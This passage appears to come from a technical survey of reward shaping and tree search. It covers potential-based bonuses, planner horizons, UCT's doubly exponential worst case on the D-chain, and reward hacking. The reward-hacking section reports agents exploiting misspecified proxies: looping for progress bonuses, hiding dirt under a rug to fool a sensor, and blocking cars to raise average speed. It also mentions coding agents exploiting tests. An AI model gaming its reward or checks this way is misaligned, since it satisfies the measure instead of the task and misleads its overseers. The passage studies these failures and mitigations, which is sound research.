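$$\text{left} = 3.645 + 0.729 \times (-5) = 0, \qquad \text{right} = 0.729 \times 9 = 6.561$$

and the same two numbers come out at any depth. The leaf values must match the shaped reward, though. If a designer adds a potential to a planner and keeps the leaf values from the task reward, the end term stays in the sum. The three-step search would still go right at $\Phi = 5$, by 6.561 to 3.645, but at $\Phi = 10$ the nook would score 7.29 and the search would go left.

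Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, calculated how long a horizon must be for the error not to matter. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and potentials between 0 and $\Phi_{\max}$, the best policy stays the best for a horizon of

$$H > \log_\gamma \frac{V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi^{**}}}{\Phi_{\max} + R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)}$$

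where $\pi^{**}$ is the second-best policy and the values are averages over starting states. In the fork, the gap between the policies is 6.561 and the denominator is $5 + 100$, so the formula calls for 27 steps. Five are enough in practice. The formula has to allow for large rewards just beyond the horizon, which the fork doesn't have. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it calls for 463 steps, far more than most planners can search. Preserving the ranking of all policies takes longer still, because the smallest gap between any two of them replaces the gap at the top.

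Canonaco and colleagues prove that, in tasks with a single goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the horizon. Those policies all end in the same state, so the end term doesn't favour any of them. In a navigation task with eight rooms, plain shaping with a finite horizon outperformed an earlier method that trains two agents to avoid the bias. The proof doesn't cover the fork, because one of its two routes never reaches the goal.

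### When altered rewards help a planner

The end term that misleads a search when the potential is wrong can also make a very shallow search sufficient. Suppose $\Phi$ equals the exact optimal values, which are 6.561 at the fork, 7.29 one step into the corridor and 0 in the nook. A one-step search then scores moving right at $0.9 \times 7.29 - 6.561 = 0$ and moving left at −6.561. The search needs no leaf values because every state's optimal shaped value is $V^* - V^* = 0$.

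The exact values aren't known in advance, but solving a simplified version of the task can approximate them. Canonaco and colleagues solved reduced versions of three Atari games and used the resulting values as potentials for DQN, a learner that approximates Q-values with a neural network. In Q\*bert, where their simplified game had no enemies, a simple network with shaping matched a more complex image-based one after about a quarter as much play. In Venture, a treasure-hunting game, shaping gave the best results by a wide margin. They used the potential there only for finding the treasure rooms, because the best path inside a room depends on where the monsters are, and a potential that ignored the monsters hurt performance.

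In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in exhaustive search with short horizons. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, hides the true state, so the agent plans over beliefs, which assign a probability to each possible state. In their test problem, RockSample, an agent on a grid examines rocks of unknown quality. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. With a short horizon, the search doesn't reach some of the rocks, so the agent takes the certain reward for leaving too early.

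Eck and colleagues tried three potentials. The first measured how certain the agent was about the rocks, the second measured how close it was to a rock it was uncertain about, and the third gave priority to becoming certain before leaving. Judged by the task reward, all three beat unshaped planning at the shortest horizons, and none did significantly worse at any horizon. The third did much better than the other two. Its designers knew the planner was leaving too early and chose a potential that counteracts this mistake.

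Like a leaf value, a potential cannot correct the errors that a sampling planner makes higher in the tree. Sorg and colleagues show why with two paths, $s_1 \to s_2 \to s_3$ and $s_1 \to s_4 \to s_3$, which both have a task return of zero. Any potential gives both paths the same return, $-\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_3)$. A general reward can give them different returns, for example by penalising $s_2$ because it lies next to a pit. This can help when the planner samples too few outcomes to detect the risk of falling in. But a general reward can also change which policy is optimal.

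Their experiments with Sparse Sampling, a planner that tries every action but samples only a few outcomes of each, support this. They used a noisy version of the five-by-five pit mazes in which one move in five went sideways, and the planner sampled two outcomes per action. To increase the task reward the agent collected, a gradient method adjusted either one number per state, used as a potential, or one number per transition, used as a general reward. Over 100 mazes per setting, general rewards beat potentials at every depth and came close to optimal behaviour. With exact leaf values, searching one step ahead worked better than searching three, because each extra level adds sampling noise to the estimates.

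Guo and colleagues trained their Atari bonuses with a version of the same gradient method. Their UCT agent ran 100 simulations per move, each 100 frames long. Computing the bonus raised the time per move from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so they also tested unshaped searches with twice the depth or twice as many simulations, which took slightly longer than that. Mean scores over 20 games varied widely:

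| Game | UCT alone | UCT with learned bonus | Better of deeper or wider UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 |
| Q\*bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |
| UpNDown | 127,515 | 103,351 | 144,410 |

In three games, including Asterix, the bonus improved on plain UCT, but by less than extra search did. In four games, including UpNDown, the mean score was lower with the bonus than without it. Training a bonus on the task score therefore works well on average, but it lacks the kind of guarantee that potential-based shaping has.

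*SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for robot control, uses a potential that changes as the agent learns. It builds on a planner that looks only three steps ahead. The planner samples a batch of action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted returns, and centres the next batch on them. In a task that rewards only final success, almost every three-step sequence has a predicted return of zero, so the planner keeps a random selection and averages noise. SLOPE sets each state's potential to the highest Q-value in that state, taken from a slowly updated copy of the value network, and trains both the reward model and the Q-values on the shaped reward.

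Li and colleagues ran 20 trials per task on a real robot arm after about an hour of training. SLOPE succeeded in 65% of trials at pushing a cube and 65% at grasping one. MoDem, which also learns from demonstrations but does not use a potential, succeeded in 15% and 35%. With so few trials, the pushing result (13 successes against 3) is much firmer than the grasping result (13 against 7).

Simulations by Li and colleagues show why the choice of bonus matters. They added three exploration bonuses to MoDem that rewarded novel states or disagreement among learned predictions. Two of the three helped substantially when the task was to pick up and place an object. When the task was to insert a peg into a hole, where few movements succeed, MoDem with any of the three bonuses did worse than MoDem alone, while SLOPE succeeded about 90% of the time. Unfamiliar transitions are easy to find in that task,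 but most have nothing to do with inserting the peg.

It is less clear how much of SLOPE's advantage comes from the potential itself, because the method also deliberately skews its value estimates upwards so that rare successes count for more. Removing the potential and this optimism together caused a severe drop in performance, but the test doesn't separate their contributions. Sorg and colleagues' lemma implies that if the learned Q-values were exact for the shaped reward, the potential would cancel and leave the planner's choices unchanged. The potential's benefit must therefore arise while the values are still inexact, when it gives the reward model nonzero targets to predict.

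Performance was best when the potential equalled the estimated value, and it fell when Li and colleagues scaled the potential up further. They suggest that a stronger shaping signal overshadows the task reward. Under the invariance theorem, no bounded potential can do that, however large, so the harm must come from the three-step search and the still-inaccurate value estimates, which the theorem does not cover.

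## Shaped rewards whose best behaviour is the wrong one

A bonus that is not potential-based can make the wrong behaviour optimal under the shaped reward. A planner may then add up rewards correctly, use exact leaf values and still fail at the task, often because repeating a loop gives more reward than finishing.

### Loops that pay

The football agent with a bonus for touching the ball is the standard example. In the version that *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells, the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Suppose each touch pays $\beta$, and touching the ball and backing off takes two steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, doing this forever is worth

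$$\beta + 0.9^2\beta + 0.9^4\beta + \dots = \frac{\beta}{1 - 0.81} = 5.26\beta$$

If a goal gives a reward of 1 and takes ten steps to score, its discounted value is $0.9^9 = 0.387$. If we ignore any touches on the way to the goal, vibrating is the better choice when the bonus per touch is above 0.074.

A loop of $L$ steps that earns a discounted bonus $C$ each time round is worth $C/(1-\gamma^L)$ if repeated forever. Designers usually create such loops by rewarding progress without penalising setbacks, as with the bicycle that rode in circles. Potential-based shaping gives looping no advantage because it adds the same total to every policy's return.

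Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this mistake directly. Their agent crosses a nine-by-nine grid to a goal, through the only gap in a line of walls or lava. It learns with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts a policy network in small steps. One bonus used the straight-line distance to the goal as a potential. Another used the same distance but kept only the gains:

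$$F(s,s') = \max\left(0,\ \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right)$$

Stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning round again takes six actions and earns up to 0.118. At $\gamma = 0.99$, repeating this is worth up to $0.118/(1 - 0.99^6) \approx 2.0$. A direct run to the goal earns 1 in bonuses and just under 1 in task reward, and discounting reduces both. Success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs each, were:

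| Bonus | Wall task | Lava task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Distance as a potential | 97% | 61% |
| Distance, gains only | 0% | 0% |

With the gains-only bonus, the trained agents looped in almost every test episode. Early in training, agents with this bonus fell into the lava in 8% of episodes, compared with 23% for agents with no bonus. A designer who tracked only deaths would have thought the bonus was working.

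An agent can also loop when the reward's best behaviour is the right one. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agent's view and used the shortest-path distance as a potential, three of ten runs on the wall task also got stuck in loops. That bonus leaves the best behaviour essentially unchanged, so the loops came from the learning. They tested one explanation, a small positive reward for standing still far from the goal, but reversing it did not remove the loops.

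### Why harmless proxies are rare

Could a designer find a bonus that lacks potential form but never rewards a change for the worse? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied a general version of this question. They call the reward that the agent optimises a proxy, and a shaped reward is one kind of proxy. A proxy $\tilde R$ and a task reward $R$ are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

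$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) > J_{\tilde R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi')$$

The proxy and task rewards are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the task return. Two policies may have equal returns under either reward.

In one example, a robot chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

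The condition is so demanding because returns are linear in visit counts. For a policy $\pi$ with the discounted visit counts $\lambda_\pi(s,a)$ from Grześ's formula,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \lambda_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with the same task return lie on a flat sheet, and the sheets for different returns are parallel. The proxy return has its own set of parallel sheets. If the two sets line up and their returns increase in the same direction, both rewards rank all policies identically. If one set is tilted relative to the other, some changes to a policy raise one return and lower the other. Because the sheets are flat, the tilt is the same everywhere, so moving to a region of better policies doesn't remove the conflict. Any set of policies that includes small changes in every direction around a single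 policy therefore contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

The fork shows how easily this happens even when the optimum is right. Take the version with side doors and a bonus of 0.5 in the nook. The best policy goes right and walks to the prize under either reward. Now compare two slightly worse policies:

| Policy | Shaped return | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left one time in ten, otherwise reaches the prize | 6.405 | 5.905 |
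| Always turns right, but leaves by the first door one time in twenty | 6.233 | 6.233 |

The first policy scores higher under the shaped reward and lower under the task reward. A left turn lowers the task return by 6.561 but the shaped return by only 1.561, while leaving by a door lowers both by 6.561. The ranking still reverses when both mistakes are ten or a hundred times rarer, so reversals occur arbitrarily close to the optimum.

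The theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any decision process with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set of stationary policies. A stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. A set of stationary policies is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every stationary policy with sufficiently similar probabilities. On any set the theorem covers, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, the set of those whose returns are within any fixed positive distance of the best return, and the set of nearly deterministic ones.

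It does not apply to finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies. In the side-door fork at $b = 0.5$, a deterministic agent can reach the prize, enter the nook or leave by a door. These earn 6.561, 5 and 0 under the shaped reward, and 6.561, 0 and 0 under the task reward. The bonus only breaks the tie between entering the nook and leaving by a door, so the rewards are unhackable on this set.

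Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set with at least two different visit counts allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the task reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The original fork, without doors, does not meet that condition. It offers a single choice, so a proxy can only keep the order of the two routes, reverse it or make them equal.

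The same paper proves a similar theorem for planners that have the right reward but the wrong transition probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability after any action, a reversal can be no larger than about $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is $100\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $10{,}000\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. A planner with a learned model may therefore have reversals caused by model errors as well as by the reward, and longer horizons allow model errors to cause larger ones.

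Unhackability is arguably too strict a standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts reversals between policies that no learner would try, and a hackable proxy need not lead to bad behaviour in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the task reward under some reference policy is hackable only if optimising it gives a lower task return than the reference policy's. A bonus of 0.5 in the fork is harmless by that standard. This test seems more useful for a planner because it concerns the policy that optimisation produces.

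### Stronger learners and wrong rewards

Whether an agent finds the bad optimum depends on how well it optimises. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic test of this. Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments: traffic control, the response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy and scored it on the task reward. Their main experiment varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Other experiments varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

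Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. On five of the nine proxies they also earned less task reward, and on four of those five the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The task was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road, so the many vehicles already on the motorway kept their speed while the few on the slip road stayed stuck there.

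Some proxies led to bad behaviour even though they correlated positively with the task reward. Only the speed proxy correlated negatively. More capability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks scored more points in the actual game because they survived longer. With another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, the task reward did not drop as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training.

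These agents are small by current standards, and their simulators make it hard to say exactly how far a proxy departs from its task. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an environment in which one can count the difference. A robot on a five-by-five grid can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The task reward counts deliveries, while the proxy comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt. Over any episode,

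$$\text{proxy total} = \text{task total} + \text{cost total}$$

where the cost is 1 for each piece of dirt the robot covers, plus 1 if it ends the episode still carrying a piece. The proxy is therefore the task reward plus a bonus of 1 for every piece hidden or never delivered.

Without discounting, covering all four pieces of dirt and delivering all four earn the same proxy total. But the agent used $\gamma = 0.95$, and covering is quicker because it needs no trips to the bin, so covering earns a higher discounted total. The trained agent reached a sensor reading of 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered nothing.

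Osei then subtracted 2 for each unit of cost. By the identity, the agent's total is now the task total minus the cost, so hiding dirt loses a point. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces, with the same sensor reading of 23. It also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of delivery, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Both results come from a single layout, and the check of the identity seems to miscount the cells the first agent cleared. It counts two, but the grid starts with 20 clean cells, so a reading of 23 means three were cleared.

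A reward whose best behaviour is wrong matters less when the learner never gets close to that behaviour. Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, trained PPO agents on puzzles from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with at most 30 seconds of search per attempt. They compared eight reward designs and one method that learns from preferences between plans. A good plan should achieve as many subgoals as possible, and among plans that achieve equally many, shorter is better. They built one reward to respect this order and argued that none of the other designs guarantees it. Agents trained with the order-preserving reward solved 38.9% of puzzles. Those trained with a plain reward at the end solved 40.4%, and those trained with a potential-based bonus solved 41.6%, often with much longer plans. With three runs per method, these differences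 are small.

The weakest of the eight rewards, at 28.1%, was for relative progress, the change in the number of subgoals divided by the current number. Going from one subgoal to two earns 1 and going back loses only ½, so an agent can gain reward by repeating the two moves. Shuhailo and colleagues do not attribute the poor result to loops, and a reward given only for new records, which an agent cannot exploit this way, also did poorly, at 32.6%.

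### More search cures the error, then restores it

In the fork with $b = 1$, as the earlier table showed, an exhaustive search without leaf values goes right only at depths 5 to 10. For any bonus $b$, a search of depth $d$ scores the nook at

$$b\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{d-1}) = 10b\,(1 - 0.9^d)$$

From depth 5 on, the search goes right as long as this score stays below 6.561. At $b = 1$ the score passes 6.561 once $0.9^d < 0.3439$, which first happens at $d = 11$. The size of the bonus decides how long the good stretch lasts:

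| Bonus per step | Depths at which the search goes right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 and above |
| 0.66 | 5 to 48 |
| 0.8 | 5 to 16 |
| 1 | 5 to 10 |
| 1.3 | 5 to 6 |
| 1.7 | none |

In the second row, the bonus of 0.66 is just above the threshold of 0.656, so the reward is misspecified, but a designer who tested it at any practical depth beyond four steps would find nothing wrong. A planner with a larger budget or accurate leaf values would then fail on a reward that had passed those tests.

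*MONA* (2025) makes the same general point and proposes training agents on short horizons to prevent multi-step exploits. Lengthening the horizon does not always increase the return, and a short-sighted agent can do better by luck, as the searches of five to ten steps do at $b = 1$.

Planners with learned rewards can show a similar rise and fall. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of short clips of simulated robots. Their planner samples 256 action sequences of 20 steps around the plan of an imitation-trained policy, then averages them with more weight on those that score well. Harder search concentrates the weight on the top scorers. It changes how strongly the planner optimises rather than how far it looks ahead. For comparison, they also ran the planner on the task reward itself. The scores below are all task returns:

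| Task and labels | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running), 2,000 crowd labels | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper (hopping), 2,000 crowd labels | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic labels | 899 | 948 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic labels | 977 | 319 | 1,139 |

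On the two walking robots, the task return rose and then fell as the planner searched harder. With the human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, even though the imitation policy alone opened it every time and the reward model matched 97% of the held-out comparisons. On a window-opening task, however, harder search helped regardless of the number of labels.

Some of the damage has causes other than a wrong optimum. Even with the task reward, hard search lowered Hopper's return from 575 to 396, because the robot fell over beyond the search's 20-step horizon. On the drawer with 500 synthetic labels, the learned reward's estimate of the episode rose as the task return fell, and the arm parked in a corner absent from the training data, which fits a misspecified reward. With human labels the estimate fell too, so the planner was also doing worse on the reward it was meant to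 maximise. Coding agents that search against tests show a related pattern. *SpecBench* (2026) found that extra search did not reliably remove their exploits.

The fork with $b = 1$ has no such ambiguity. Any method that fully optimises the shaped reward goes left and earns no task reward, though missing data or a penalty on unfamiliar actions might keep a learner out of the nook.

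## How much search it takes to get past misleading early rewards

When the best behaviour under the shaped reward is also best for the task, UCT will find it given enough simulations. In the fork with side doors and a bonus of 0.5, UCT went back to the corridor at simulation 148, a number many planners can run. But if a longer path has a tempting exit at every step, the number of simulations needed can grow beyond what any computer could run.

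### A chain of tempting exits

In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) designed a decision tree called the D-chain to show how badly UCT can do. At each of $D$ steps, the agent can continue or leave. In the corrected version from *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024), an agent that leaves after continuing $d$ times receives $1-(d+1)/D$, and one that continues all $D$ times receives 1. There are no other rewards and no discounting.

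On a ten-step chain, the first exit gives a reward of 0.9, the second 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. Until the search reaches the end of the chain, the rewards it has found all favor leaving as early as possible.

### Why the visits compound

Take the moment just before the search first reaches the end, and let $m_d$ be the number of simulations so far that went on at least $d$ times. On the next simulation, the search must prefer going on to leaving at every step. Exit number $d$ has an average of $1-d/D$. Simulations that passed it have never earned more than the next exit pays, which is $1/D$ less. The exploration term has to make up that gap. For UCT with $c=\sqrt2$, this requires

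$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m_{d-1}}{m_d}} \ge \frac1D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{d-1} \ge \exp\left(\frac{m_d}{2D^2}\right)$$

Each step therefore needs a number of visits exponential in the number one step further along, and the exponentials stack up towards the root.

Coquelin and Munos also tried a polynomial variant, which replaces the logarithm with a square root so that neglected actions regain priority sooner. Orseau and Munos added the PUCT rule of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, assuming equal priors of one half. In the table, $c$ for that rule is therefore half the exploration constant.

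| Search rule | Least value of $m_{d-1}$ | Lower bound on simulations | Ten-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | $\exp(m_d/2D^2)$ | a tower of about $D-3\log_2 D-3$ exponentials | over $10^{79}$ |
| AlphaGo-style, $c=1$ | $(m_d/cD)^2$ | $2^{2^{D-1-2\log_2(cD)}}$ | over $10^{12}$ |
| Polynomial variant | $(m_d/D^2)^2$ | $2^{2^{D-2-4\log_2 D}}$ | about 18,000 |

The formulas in the third column round the inner exponent down and are loose for short chains. The last column comes from solving the inequalities one step at a time, keeping the exit's own exploration term. For UCT, the visit counts from the far end back towards the root must be at least 1, 3, 7, 16, 39, 101, 306, 1,358 and about 36,600. The root then needs about $e^{36{,}600/200}=e^{183}$ visits. A complete binary tree of depth ten has only 2,047 nodes, so an exhaustive search would finish almost at once.

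### What the 2024 paper corrected

Coquelin and Munos's lower bound of $10^{156{,}837}$ simulations for the polynomial variant at $D=20$ doesn't follow from their induction. Repeated squaring puts powers of $D$ with exponents proportional to 1 + 2 + 4 + … in the denominator, but they wrote 1 + 2 + 3 + …. With the right exponents, the bound falls below 1 and is therefore trivial.

Orseau and Munos start the squaring further from the end of the chain. Each node has at least twice as many visits as the next node, because the search prefers the exit until it has tried the exit at least as often as continuing along the chain. Working back from the end, the count exceeds $2D^4$ after a little over $4\log_2 D$ doublings, which is large enough for squaring to outweigh the division by $D^2$. The same fix works for UCT.

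The corrected growth is still doubly exponential or worse, but it starts at larger $D$. For the polynomial variant, the general formula gives a lower bound of only two simulations at $D=20$ and $2^{1024}$ at $D=32$. Orseau and Munos report $2^{1024}$ for $D=25$, but their formula gives $2^{16}$ there. The AlphaGo-style formula gives $2^{256}$ at $D=20$ and $c=2$.

### Which searches the bounds apply to

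The D-chain gives a reward only when a run ends, so every simulation returns the exact value of its route. The search fails because of how it chooses its next simulation and averages the results.

Selection causes the long wait. A search that backed up the best return instead of the average would wait just as long, because the best return seen beyond each exit would still be $1/D$ lower than the exit's own reward. Averaging slows the search after it finds the reward of 1. On the ten-step chain, UCT averages that reward with more than 36,000 lower ones, so the average rises by less than 0.00001. If UCT backed up the best return, continuing along the chain would immediately become the preferred action.

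These are worst cases, and a simple precaution solves the basic version. Orseau and Munos point out that a search can refuse to revisit an ending when outcomes are deterministic. A ten-step chain has only 11 possible endings, so such a search would find the best one within 11 simulations. They suggest using an infinite tree instead, in which every exit leads to more states. That seems closer to a shaped task, where collecting a bonus seldom ends the episode.

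A single misleading reward can slow tree search. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, describe a tree with a reward $\alpha$ at one child of the root and a reward of 1 at depth $d$ below the other. An AlphaZero-style search with equal priors needs at least $(\alpha 2^{d-1})^2$ simulations to find the larger reward, while breadth-first search needs at most $2^{d+1}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $d=20$, these bounds are about 69 billion and 2.1 million.

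### Why UCT still converges

The D-chain bounds are consistent with Kocsis and Szepesvári's convergence proof, which applies as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Search performance is usually measured by regret, the total reward lost on simulations that didn't take the best route. Coquelin and Munos write UCT's expected regret after $n$ simulations as order $N_0+\log n$. The logarithm describes the slow growth in regret once the search has settled on the best path. $N_0$ covers the time before that, and on the D-chain it is at least as large as the tower of exponentials. Because $N_0$ doesn't depend on $n$, it doesn't affect convergence in the limit, but it matters for a planner with a budget of 50 simulations.

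The original proof was also incomplete, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) pointed out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Its logarithmic term comes from bandit problems with stable payoffs, whereas payoffs inside a tree change as the search below them changes. They proved convergence with a polynomial term instead. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025) extended the result to random transitions with fixed probabilities in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*. At one permitted setting, their exploration term matches the polynomial variant in the table up to a constant. So a search rule that is guaranteed to converge can still take doubly exponential time.

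### Rules that recover sooner

Coquelin and Munos proposed making the exploration term much larger near the root, or treating every leaf as a separate arm of a single bandit problem. With either change, the worst-case amount of search grows only exponentially with depth. But the larger term makes the search sample the root's actions almost evenly for a long time, even when one is plainly better.

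More exploration can also hurt when the search still averages. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) studies artificial two-player games in which every choice that matters has one right move. It proves that with a large enough exploration constant, more UCT search leads to worse decisions, even if the search evaluates every position perfectly. The search spreads out evenly, and the averages for good and bad moves get closer.

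Orseau, Hutter and Lelis introduced √LTS, which starts a separate search at every node it visits and divides its effort among these searches in proportion to their weights. On the D-chain, they set the root's weight to 1 and every other node's weight to its reward. The exits of a ten-step chain have a combined weight of 4.5, so the search from the root always gets at least 1/5.5 of the effort, despite the rewards at the exits. For a chain of $D$ steps, √LTS reaches the goal within $(D+1)2^D$ visits, or 11,264 for ten steps. If the goal lies below an exit halfway down, the same weights reduce this to at most $2(D+1)2^{D/2}$ visits. Orseau and colleagues call these examples illustrative and don't claim that √LTS beats MCTS on reward-based problems in general. √LTS requires deterministic transitions.

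They left open where good weights come from. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) derives them during the search. One of its designs uses a learned estimate of the distance to the goal. Every node's weight stays above zero, so a bad estimate slows the search without ruling anything out. The paper's methods trained more efficiently than earlier ones on the puzzles tested, but those puzzles have a goal and no intermediate rewards that could mislead the search.

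Another approach is to choose actions at random, favouring those with higher estimates. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran UCT on the ten-step chain, and it settled on the exit worth 0.9. MENTS, an earlier algorithm that chooses at random in this way and adds a bonus for randomness, quickly found the reward of 1 at the end. The researchers then lowered the end reward to 0.5, which makes leaving at once the right choice. At a temperature of 1, MENTS estimated the value of going on at 2.74 and of leaving at 0.9, so it chose wrongly. It would have done so even with unlimited search, because its bonus for randomness had changed the optimum, as the misspecified bonuses in the previous section did.

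Painter and colleagues' own algorithm, Boltzmann tree search, keeps the random choices but leaves that reward out of the values and backs up the best estimate. At a temperature of 1, a value gap of 0.1 still leaves a 47.5% chance of going on, so roughly one simulation in 1,600 would reach the end of the ten-step chain. Painter and colleagues proved that the algorithm's expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of simulations, though at a rate that depends on the problem.

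Other work from 2026 improves parts of the search that matter less here. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) backs up a power mean, which lies between the average and the maximum. This could shorten the recovery once the search has found the end of the chain, but it would not help the search get there sooner, because a power mean never exceeds the best return seen. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) shares exploration counts among similar actions, but its finite-time bound covers a single choice, not a chain of them. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) bounds regret by a sum with one term per ending, which would be only 11 terms on the ten-step chain. However, its algorithm must be given the rewards in advance, and the early exits would then no longer be misleading.

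### How much lookahead the rewards demand

The D-chain bounds reflect both how hard the problem is and how weak the search rule is. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, offer a way to measure the problem's difficulty separately. They start with a deliberately simple planner, GORP (greedy over random policy). At each step, GORP tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random playouts to the end of the episode, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

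With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, GORP uses $T^2A^k m$ steps of experience. Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of playouts that gives it at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k\left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

and the total cost is then $T^2A^H$. If one exact sequence of actions earns the only reward, $H$ is about $T$. If every correct action earns a reward at once, $H$ is close to 1. Postponing all those rewards to the end of the episode leaves $H$ the same, because random playouts still collect them.

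On the ten-step D-chain, $H$ is 9. Shorter lookahead fails because random playouts usually leave by a poor exit, but after nine steps of lookahead, a single playout finds the end half the time. With $H$ at 9, GORP needs about 51,200 steps of experience. Getting past the misleading rewards takes no more than a nearly exhaustive search of a small tree, so almost all of UCT's $10^{79}$ simulations are due to how it allocates them.

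Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 deterministic environments from Atari, Procgen and the MiniGrid mazes, for which they computed every state and transition. They trained PPO and DQN for five million steps on each. The bound derived from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed. The next best measure, the number of steps of reward a planner must add up to choose correctly, had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58. In 104 of the environments, it was optimal to choose the action with the highest average return when followed by random play. PPO solved 80 of these, but only 15 of the other 51.

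The results for shaped rewards are weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the mazes with potential-based bonuses and compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual change. For PPO, the correlation between the two was 0.48 using the effective horizon and 0.20 using the rival measure. For DQN, the rival measure predicted better, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.35.

The theory of potentials suggests one reason. GORP's playouts run to the end of the episode, so if the potential is zero there, the bonus changes neither GORP's choices nor the exact effective horizon. Any predicted change must come from a nonzero potential at a time limit or from the approximations used to calculate the effective horizon. PPO and DQN, however, can learn faster or slower with the bonus even when it doesn't change the ranking of complete returns.

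## Experiments with games built to mislead

The D-chain is a theoretical worst case. For a more ordinary test, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, wrote six small arcade games in which the easiest points lead away from the best score. They added Butterflies, an older game with the same property, and ran 36 game-playing programs on all seven. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained a learning agent on four of the games and compared its scores with those of six planners.

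The planners came from General Video Game AI, a competition whose entrants play games they have not seen before. Each planner receives an exact simulator of the game and has 40 milliseconds to choose a move. Anderson and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search with unlimited computing would find the best route in every one of these games. The games therefore test how well a limited search copes with misleading early rewards.

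### Three traps

A greed trap offers a small early reward, and taking it prevents the player from getting a larger one later. The fork with a bonus of 0.5 is a greed trap for any search of four steps or fewer.

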